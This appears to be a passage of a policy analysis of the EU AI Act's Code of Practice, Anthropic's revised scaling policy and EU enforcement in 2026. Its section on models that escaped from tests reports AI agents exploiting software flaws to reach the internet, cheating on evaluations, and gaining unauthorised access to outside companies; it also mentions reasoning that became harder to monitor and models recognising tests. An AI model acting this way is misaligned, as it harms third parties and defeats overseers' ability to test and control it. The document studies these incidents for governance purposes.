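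- drops examples of wider risks, such as threats to free expression and the concentration of power, though it still tells developers to review risks to fundamental rights.

METR also strengthened its disclaimer. In August it had written that the template did not necessarily represent its idea of an ideal framework. In November it wrote that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires both, so by METR's account, a developer that copied the template verbatim would not comply.

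### Company policies beside the Code's measures

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published tables comparing the Code's measures with each company's public framework. One column paraphrases the measures, and the next ones describe what each company had written about them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which Campos co-wrote, had in July matched company practices to the measures.

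The Institute compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies from the spring of 2025, which predate the final Code, with versions that Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind had issued between July and September. Its table on identifying risks gives this picture:

| Company | Main risks in its framework | Process for finding new risks | Published risk scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, automated AI research; cyber under review | None in the policy, though testing and bug bounties may help | No |
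| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Adversarial testing and bug bounties | No |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research; misalignment still exploratory | A promise to keep looking for other severe risks | No |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with experts, then new tests | Yes, in words |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | None set out | Five critical steps towards a weapon, but no full scenarios |

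The Code requires written scenarios for each risk, and the lack of these was the most common gap. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described their risk modelling in general terms, without specific methods, lists of scenarios or complete models. Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, was the only exception.

Harmful manipulation was nearly as rare. Only Google DeepMind had made it a risk domain, in a framework dated 22 September, less than two months after Google announced that it would sign the Code. The Code also calls the risk "harmful manipulation". It may therefore have influenced the framework, but this is undocumented. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to early research on which dangers were likely to be most severe.

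The Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised one at Seoul.

The comparison is limited because Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring signatories to set measurable thresholds for every risk they identify. The Code requires tiers only for its four specified risks, so a company could fail the Institute's version and still meet the Code. The Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) paraphrases Measure 4.2 more closely.

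The other limit is that the Institute could compare only public documents. The Framework a signatory sent to the AI Office may include items that its public documents lack, so a missing item in the table is not evidence of a breach.

### Anthropic's separate document for legal duties

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic responded to the new rules by publishing a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). It wrote that the FCF would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it thought best practice should be even where that differed from the law.

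SB 53 probably explains the timing of the FCF's publication better than the Code does, because the Code does not require developers to publish the whole framework. But the content of the FCF fits the Code better than the RSP ever did. It covers cyber offence, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also has tiers for judging a model's capabilities against these risks, and measures to protect model weights and respond to incidents.

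In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website about its voluntary commitments, listed harmful manipulation among the subjects of the FCF. It was the only risk specified in the Code that the December announcement had not mentioned. Anthropic may have widened the document or only described it more fully. Either way, the Code is the most likely source, because it requires every signatory to assess manipulation, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks. This is the clearest sign that the Code changed what Anthropic puts in writing, since the company had left manipulation out of its commitments in 2025.

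In February 2026 Anthropic said it addresses the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act through public documents "including its Frontier Compliance Framework". It did not specify whether this is also the Framework it gave to the AI Office. It counted these laws as a success for the RSP, which it had hoped would inform legislation.

Keeping the two documents separate has a practical advantage, because a policy that must satisfy several regulators tends to fill up with detail that matters to only one of them. It also lets Anthropic change the RSP without changing its legal commitments. In the December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety practices as competition grew. Two months later, it openly withdrew one of its best-known promises, which was in the voluntary RSP.

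### Version 3 of the RSP

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
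| The model helps to make novel weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state attackers |
| The model has the access and ability to commit high-stakes sabotage | Describe its abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
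| The model automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | Strong arguments covering states, the company's own insiders and the models |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, US politics had turned towards competitiveness, and federal safety rules had made little progress. Third, some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. RAND considers SL5, its level for stopping the most capable state attackers, currently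 unachievable.

The first reason also matters for the Code, because Measure 4.1 likewise relies on measurable capability levels that the developer defines in advance. If Anthropic, after two and a half years of practice, often could not tell whether a model had reached such a level, other signatories will probably have the same trouble. The Code handles this somewhat better than the old RSP did, since it requires a safety margin and a risk estimate in addition to the tier. But a margin only shifts the level and does not make the test results clearer.

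Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards far in advance, calling such lists "overly rigid", and now asks developers to argue that a model is safe. The Code still calls for signatories to outline the safeguards for every tier they define, a feature of early company frameworks that Anthropic introduced and has since partly given up.

### The end of the implied pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic described the RSP as its public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3 omits that pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

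Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Its clause on competitors had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards in such a case. Version 3 makes that exception the default, so Anthropic now starts with a lower set of promises and adds stronger ones if its rivals do the same.

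It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

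Anthropic considers a situation between these cases likely, in which several companies have such models and at least one is careless. The policy requires no delay there. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Removing the pledge therefore did not end pauses, but outsiders can no longer use the RSP to predict most of them.

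### Version 3 beside Measure 4.2

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The RSP no longer contains such a general rule. Williams and Freund do not compare the two on this point, but the difference is clear from the texts.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, and rivals have similar models with weaker safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes of misuse and advise policymakers on how to detect the threat. It recommends that the industry have security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop state attackers, but doesn't promise to reach that level itself. It might judge the industry-wide risk from AI to be high and justify releasing the model partly on the grounds that it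 adds little to that risk. If that argument played a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report, after which Anthropic could release the model.

Under the Code, Anthropic would have to determine that its own model's risks were acceptable, with a safety margin, before releasing it. High overall risk would not be enough to stop the release, nor would rivals' weak safeguards be enough to justify it. The two rules could still lead to the same result if the AI Office accepted the argument about added risk, a possibility the Code leaves open. Otherwise, Anthropic would need a stricter rule for Europe than the RSP provides.

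This difference is not evidence that Anthropic has broken the Code. Williams and Freund do not suggest that it has, and they note that the company has the FCF for its legal obligations. The Code applies to the Framework that Anthropic gives the AI Office and to the decisions the company makes under that Framework, whatever its voluntary policy allows.

### The risks that Anthropic removed

Version 3 also narrowed the list of dangers. Anthropic split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel types, added sabotage, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons along with its references to cyber operations. Set beside the Code's specified risks, its documents now divide as follows:

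| Specified risk in the Code | RSP version 2.2 | RSP version 3 | FCF, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical and biological only | All four kinds of weapon |
| Loss of control | Partly, through automated research | Sabotage and automated research | Sabotage and loss of control |
| Cyber offence | Under assessment, no threshold | No threshold | Included |
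| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Included by July 2026 |

Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic did not explain why it removed the radiological, nuclear and cyber entries. They guessed that the company now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's August template had also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, for similar reasons. METR argued that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people, and that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a model cannot supply. OpenAI had kept these two risks as subjects for research only, and Meta's list included neither. The removal brought Anthropic's voluntary policy closer to those of its competitors and further from the Code.

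The reasoning is sound for nuclear weapons in the hands of small groups but weaker for cyberattacks. By 2026, models had become much better at hacking, and Anthropic itself was limiting some cyber uses to vetted professionals. The omission matters less than it would have a year earlier, because the FCF covers cyberattacks and is backed by SB 53. But Anthropic still uses the RSP to set out what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its recommendations there no longer include a separate threshold for cyberattacks.

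### Risk Reports

In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and describes the threats, the evidence of the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether and why the benefits justify that risk.

Williams and Freund consider the information broadly consistent with what the Code expects developers to send the AI Office, which makes the Risk Reports the closest public counterpart to a Model Report. The two differ in some important ways:

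- *Timing.* A Model Report is due when a model reaches the market. A Risk Report follows a calendar and may describe a model months after its release, though Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.
- *Internal models.* Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.
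- *Benefits.* Anthropic weighs the benefits of its models against the risks, which the final Code does not require, and it judges the benefits itself.
- *Outsiders.* The Code makes outside testing of the model the default. Anthropic requires outside review of the report only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that matters, or when the Trust asks for it.

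The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on a series of claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic states its confidence in many of these claims in words, including "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely", a form of estimate the Code would accept. The report also covers unreleased models and the limits of its argument, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reader who disagrees with a claim can see how much of the conclusion depends on it, which a summary under the Code need not allow.

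### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026 and logged the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Report within the company. Anthropic must now give it to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance were previously entitled to it. Anthropic must also disclose when it has cut something from the public version.

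Most of the effort went into defining the thresholds. In version 3.0 a model crossed the line on automated research if it could compress two years of progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant faster progress in AI or only more productive researchers, and Anthropic replied that it meant the former. Version 3.4 has two tests, either of which is enough:

1. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
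2. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms combine to give a ninefold gain in a year. Two such years of progress in one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold depends on the total speed of progress, so Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down by as much.

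Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3 also removed version 2.2's lower threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's models were approaching that threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3, the company had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Anthropic already publishes reports on sabotage risk for its strongest models, and version 3 still covers that risk, which partly makes up for the removal. But outsiders no longer have an early threshold for automated research that they can hold the company to.

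Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires a more capable model but less severe harm, so it is not clearly stricter or looser than the old one.

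### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3 of Anthropic's policy but came to view it more positively. In their account, Anthropic had three choices once it believed that it could not meet its own standards alone. It could keep its promise and pause, falling behind competitors. It could keep the promise but use the clause on competitors to escape it, which would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They preferred the last option because they thought an honest policy was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They also noted that the ASL-3 protections remained in place and that Anthropic had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard of similar cost.

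They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and thought it could have promised more without much difficulty, such as a minimum level of safety spending or board approval for every release above a certain capability.

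Their most pointed criticism was that Anthropic's argument supports regulation, so the company should do more to get it. Anthropic later did some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November pause, its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation (Amodei, 2026). The EU already had part of what the argument calls for. OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted Measure 4.2, so Anthropic's main American rivals, except Meta, are subject to the same rule on going ahead in Europe. However, the Code cannot hold back models that a company never brings to the European market.

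Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises, particularly on pausing, without publishing Risk Reports in return. The risk is real because many had modelled their frameworks on the RSP. The Code limits it, since a signatory can rewrite its voluntary policy but must still decide whether its risks are acceptable and justify the answer to the AI Office. But companies can also affect how strictly the Office reads the Code. If most of them came to accept that holding back a model makes sense only when competitors do the same, that view would become best practice in the Code's sense, and the Office would have to demand more than any of them did voluntarily.

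## Enforcement begins (August to December 2026)

For a year after the first companies signed the Code, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied but the European Commission could not enforce them. From 2 August 2026 it could investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office could use these powers to challenge the Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories sent it.

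### Powers and staff

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any point, from any provider of a general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | When the information it has is not enough, or when its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance or new safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate |

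*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these as an escalating sequence. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access or corrections. If the developer offers commitments during the talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to developers generally. The clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties relevant to the safety chapter. Before the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still restrict a model or fine its developer, but it needs the AI Office's own testing to change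 a company's safeguards directly.

That testing depends on a small team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100 staff on AI safety, and Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is hiring, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement includes a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had requested.

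The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 sets only one ceiling. The grounds for fines listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include breaking the Act intentionally or negligently and giving the Commission incomplete or misleading answers.

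Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. To fine a signatory that ignores its own Framework, the Commission has to show that the signatory also broke the Act.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Some accounts give 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had told Euractiv that the Commission first used its powers "this week".

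There were two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had chosen developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal queries. A smaller group, which Virkkunen did not name but which included developers of the "most advanced" models, received questions about safety and security:

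- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. He reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects developers to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

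Three of these subjects match duties that the Code added to company practice or made stricter: security against insiders and the model itself, outside evaluation by default, and access for evaluators after release. No questions about risk tiers or how a company decided that a risk was acceptable appear in public accounts. The AI Office may have asked about these privately, or may have thought it already had the answers in the Frameworks. But it appears to have started with the duties that are easiest to check, such as letting outsiders test a model.

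The letters are titled "Simple request for information", which suggests a mild first step. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Models that escaped from tests

The requests followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

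On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, the AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen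 was probably describing the August requests, which covered the same subjects, though the AI Office may have sent later ones about the incidents.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover a model that causes harm before release. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions" because the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks resources and political backing.

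The Commission has the better case on the duties, because a developer cannot assess and mitigate a model's risks at Union level if it ignores what the model does in training. Its case on remedies is weaker, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all presuppose a model that people can already get. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out that a company can shut down the model that caused the problem and carry on with a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out the safeguards they expect and check whether signatories follow the Code, which requires them to reassess risks after a serious incident. One safeguard could be cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem, which would do more than a recall for a model in testing.

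In one case, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report. The report concerned an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Code gives signatories 2 to 15 days to file such a report, depending on the harm. The failure happened before the Commission could fine anyone, which would complicate a penalty.

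By early December the Commission had not announced any formal finding of non-compliance, order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models, though four months is a short time for that. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

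### An EU reading of Commitment 8

The AI Office also needs to interpret the Code's general terms. On 28 October the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8, which covers how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk. The study examines how to interpret the commitment and what developers should do first.

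It applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles that a duty should be proportionate and that a reading should leave the rule with practical effect. It compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities.

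The comparison with other industries matters because AI companies do not control it. The Code defines best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept among themselves, so a study of AI developers alone would tend to confirm what they already do. A company whose head of research also signs off on risk could point out that its competitors do the same, but that argument would be harder to make against a checklist drawn partly from industries that separate the two jobs. The checklist's items are recommendations, but the AI Office could turn them into questions under Article 91.

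Commitment 8 is also an easy place to start, because many industries have used the Three Lines model behind it for decades. No other industry has experience with a risk tier for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. The AI Office could still learn from aviation and nuclear power how a regulator sets a limit on risk.

### Martino Lena's argument about definitions

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. The Code names the points at which companies must disclose something, but companies largely decide what is relevant and how to describe it. She acknowledges that the safety chapter requires companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but objects that they also decide how much justification is enough.

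Her main concern is with value judgements that look like technical methods. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes when it tested for dangerous abilities. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer's cyber tier begins at 40 per cent on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 30, fails 50 and refuses 20:

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Tier reached? |
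|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30 of 100, or 30% | No |
| Leave out | 30 of 80, or 37.5% | No |
| Count as successes | 50 of 100, or 50% | Yes |

OpenAI chose the most cautious treatment. Martino Lena calls this defensible but objects that nothing in the card identifies it as a judgment about whether it is worse to overstate a model's abilities or to miss them.

She gives two more examples. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment, or tendency to act as intended. Better science could measure more precisely how much harder monitoring had become, but somebody would still have to decide how much to accept. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then promised a few days later to bring outside evaluators into the company. She doesn't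 accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but argues that safety should not depend on a company's goodwill or on its commercial interests happening to favor safety.

Her remedy is a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office and introduced in the next revision of the Code. It would list the steps, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, at which developers cannot avoid a value judgement. Developers would state what they decided at each step and on what principle. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies and ask outliers for their reasons. Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too ambitious while the technology moves this fast.

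The proposal would fix a weakness in current oversight. The AI Office can already ask any company how it treats refusals, but only once it notices that there is something to ask about. A common taxonomy would give it comparable answers from every signatory. Some of the groundwork exists, because signatories must already record their key risk decisions. But if every company decided to tolerate the same loss of monitoring, the taxonomy would only record that they had all made the same choice, and the AI Office would still need its own standard for rejecting it. Companies might also learn to write polished but uninformative answers under each heading.

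### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The RSP allows this because its test counts expected as well as observed progress.

The Framework Anthropic gave the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a matching tier. The steps below are for a hypothetical case in which another signatory's Framework has one, with the same wording, and that signatory makes the same announcement. They are based on a reading of the Code's text, and the AI Office might read it differently.

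The signatory's first problem would be the tier itself, because Measure 4.1 ties tiers to what a model can do, and a company's speed of progress is not a model capability. The RSP's alternative test, whether models could replace all of the company's researchers at an affordable cost, fits the Code much better. The signatory could keep the speed of progress as a second condition.

A company's expectations would probably not put a current model in the tier, because a model's tier depends on its tested abilities plus the safety margin. But Measure 4.2 also requires a signatory to act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will become unacceptable. A company that has told investors what it expects from its next models would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the risk.

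The forecast in the signatory's Framework would also have to match the announcement. Suppose the signatory expects to reach the tier in 8 months, but the security that its Framework outlines for the tier will take 12 months to build. It would have to start building now. For the four months in between, it would also have to find equally good interim protection or hold the model back, unless it could show that the risk was acceptable without that security.

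If this was the signatory's highest tier for loss of control, it would need to define a higher one before its models reached this one, because the Code requires at least one tier that they have not reached. It would send the AI Office the revised Framework with an explanation of the changes. It would also have good reason to assess its Framework before the yearly assessment was due, since a change in how a company trains its models can trigger an assessment, and handing much of the research to AI is such a change. If the new methods undermined the reasons for releasing a model already on the market, it would have to update that model's report.

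Then it would decide whether the risks were acceptable, and either go ahead or add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Unlike Anthropic's remaining promises to delay in the RSP, this rule applies regardless of who is ahead.

The weak point is timing, because Anthropic's announcement concerned future models and the Code requires no Model Report until a model reaches the market. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for the forecast, the evidence behind it and the plans for safeguards before then. The public has no such power, and learned about this threshold from Anthropic's voluntary policy and a filing for investors.
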